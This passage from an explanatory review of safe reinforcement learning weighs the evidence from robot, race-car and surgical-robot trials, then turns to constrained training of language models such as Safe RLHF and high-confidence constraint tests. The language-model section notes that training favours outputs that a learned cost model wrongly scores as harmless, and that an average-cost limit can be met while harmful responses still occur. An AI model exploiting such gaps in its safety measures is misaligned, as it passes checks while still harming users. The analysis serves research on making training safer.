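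Even if all three runs stayed within the limit, the failure rate per run could be as high as 63%. Counting all 225 episodes separately would lower this to 1.3%, but episodes in the same run share a model and a history, so they aren't independent. The three runs also appear to share one initial dataset, and a flaw in it could affect all of them. Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL in simulation, training five initial models for each task and running each one five times. SBSRL kept within its limits in all 25 runs on each task, but the five models for a task came from the same dataset, so these runs weren't fully independent either.

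### The missing comparison

The two race-car studies come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich and use the same task, so they are not independent confirmation. Neither reports running a model-free learner on the car. The surgical-robot trial included model-free competitors, but it compared them with a method whose recovery policy can be either model-based or model-free.

Training time is probably one reason for the gap. The model-free algorithms in the simulated comparisons typically trained for 5 to 10 million steps. At 60 steps per second, that would take 23 to 46 hours of continuous driving, plus time to return the car to its starting position after each episode. A fairer test would give a model-free learner the same 25,000 transitions and the same cautious policy, then count every collision for both methods over several dozen runs.

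Some engineers keep robots safe without either approach. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on simple geometric rules, on the grounds that constrained learning and shields often need complex coordination between robots and special hardware. When the robot stops making progress, it replays successful segments of a human demonstration. The researchers claim that their system's safety and autonomy are similar to those of the more elaborate systems. Fixed rules may well be enough when the danger is easy to describe, such as leaving a marked workspace, but they are less suited to hazards that depend on speed or people's movements.

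### Language models

Researchers have also applied constrained learning to language models, where the harm comes from the text a system produces. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second, then used a Lagrangian method to increase reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. Human evaluators judged about 53% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before this training and about 2.5% harmful after three rounds of it.

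In language-model training, the learner is model-free, but the result of each action is known. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the text with that word or fragment added. The program can also go back and try another continuation. Unsafe text does no damage during training if nobody acts on it, so exploration is much less dangerous than on a robot. This changes once the model talks with a person over several turns or operates other software, because their responses are not known in advance.

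In the single-response case, the learned cost is the main source of uncertainty. Training favours responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, much as a robot's policy favours actions whose danger its critic underestimates. The limit also still applies to the average cost, so a model can satisfy it while giving some harmful responses. If harmless responses score −1 and harmful ones score 10, a model that gives a harmful response 5% of the time has an average cost of −0.45, which is within a limit of zero.

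In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a statistical test to this approach. They train against a stricter cost limit than the one they need, then accept the resulting model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the real limit. They prove that the probability of returning an unsafe model is no higher than a chosen level, and they tested the procedure on three language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The test accounts for the limited number of sampled responses, but it measures harm with the learned cost model, so it can't detect harm that the cost model misses.
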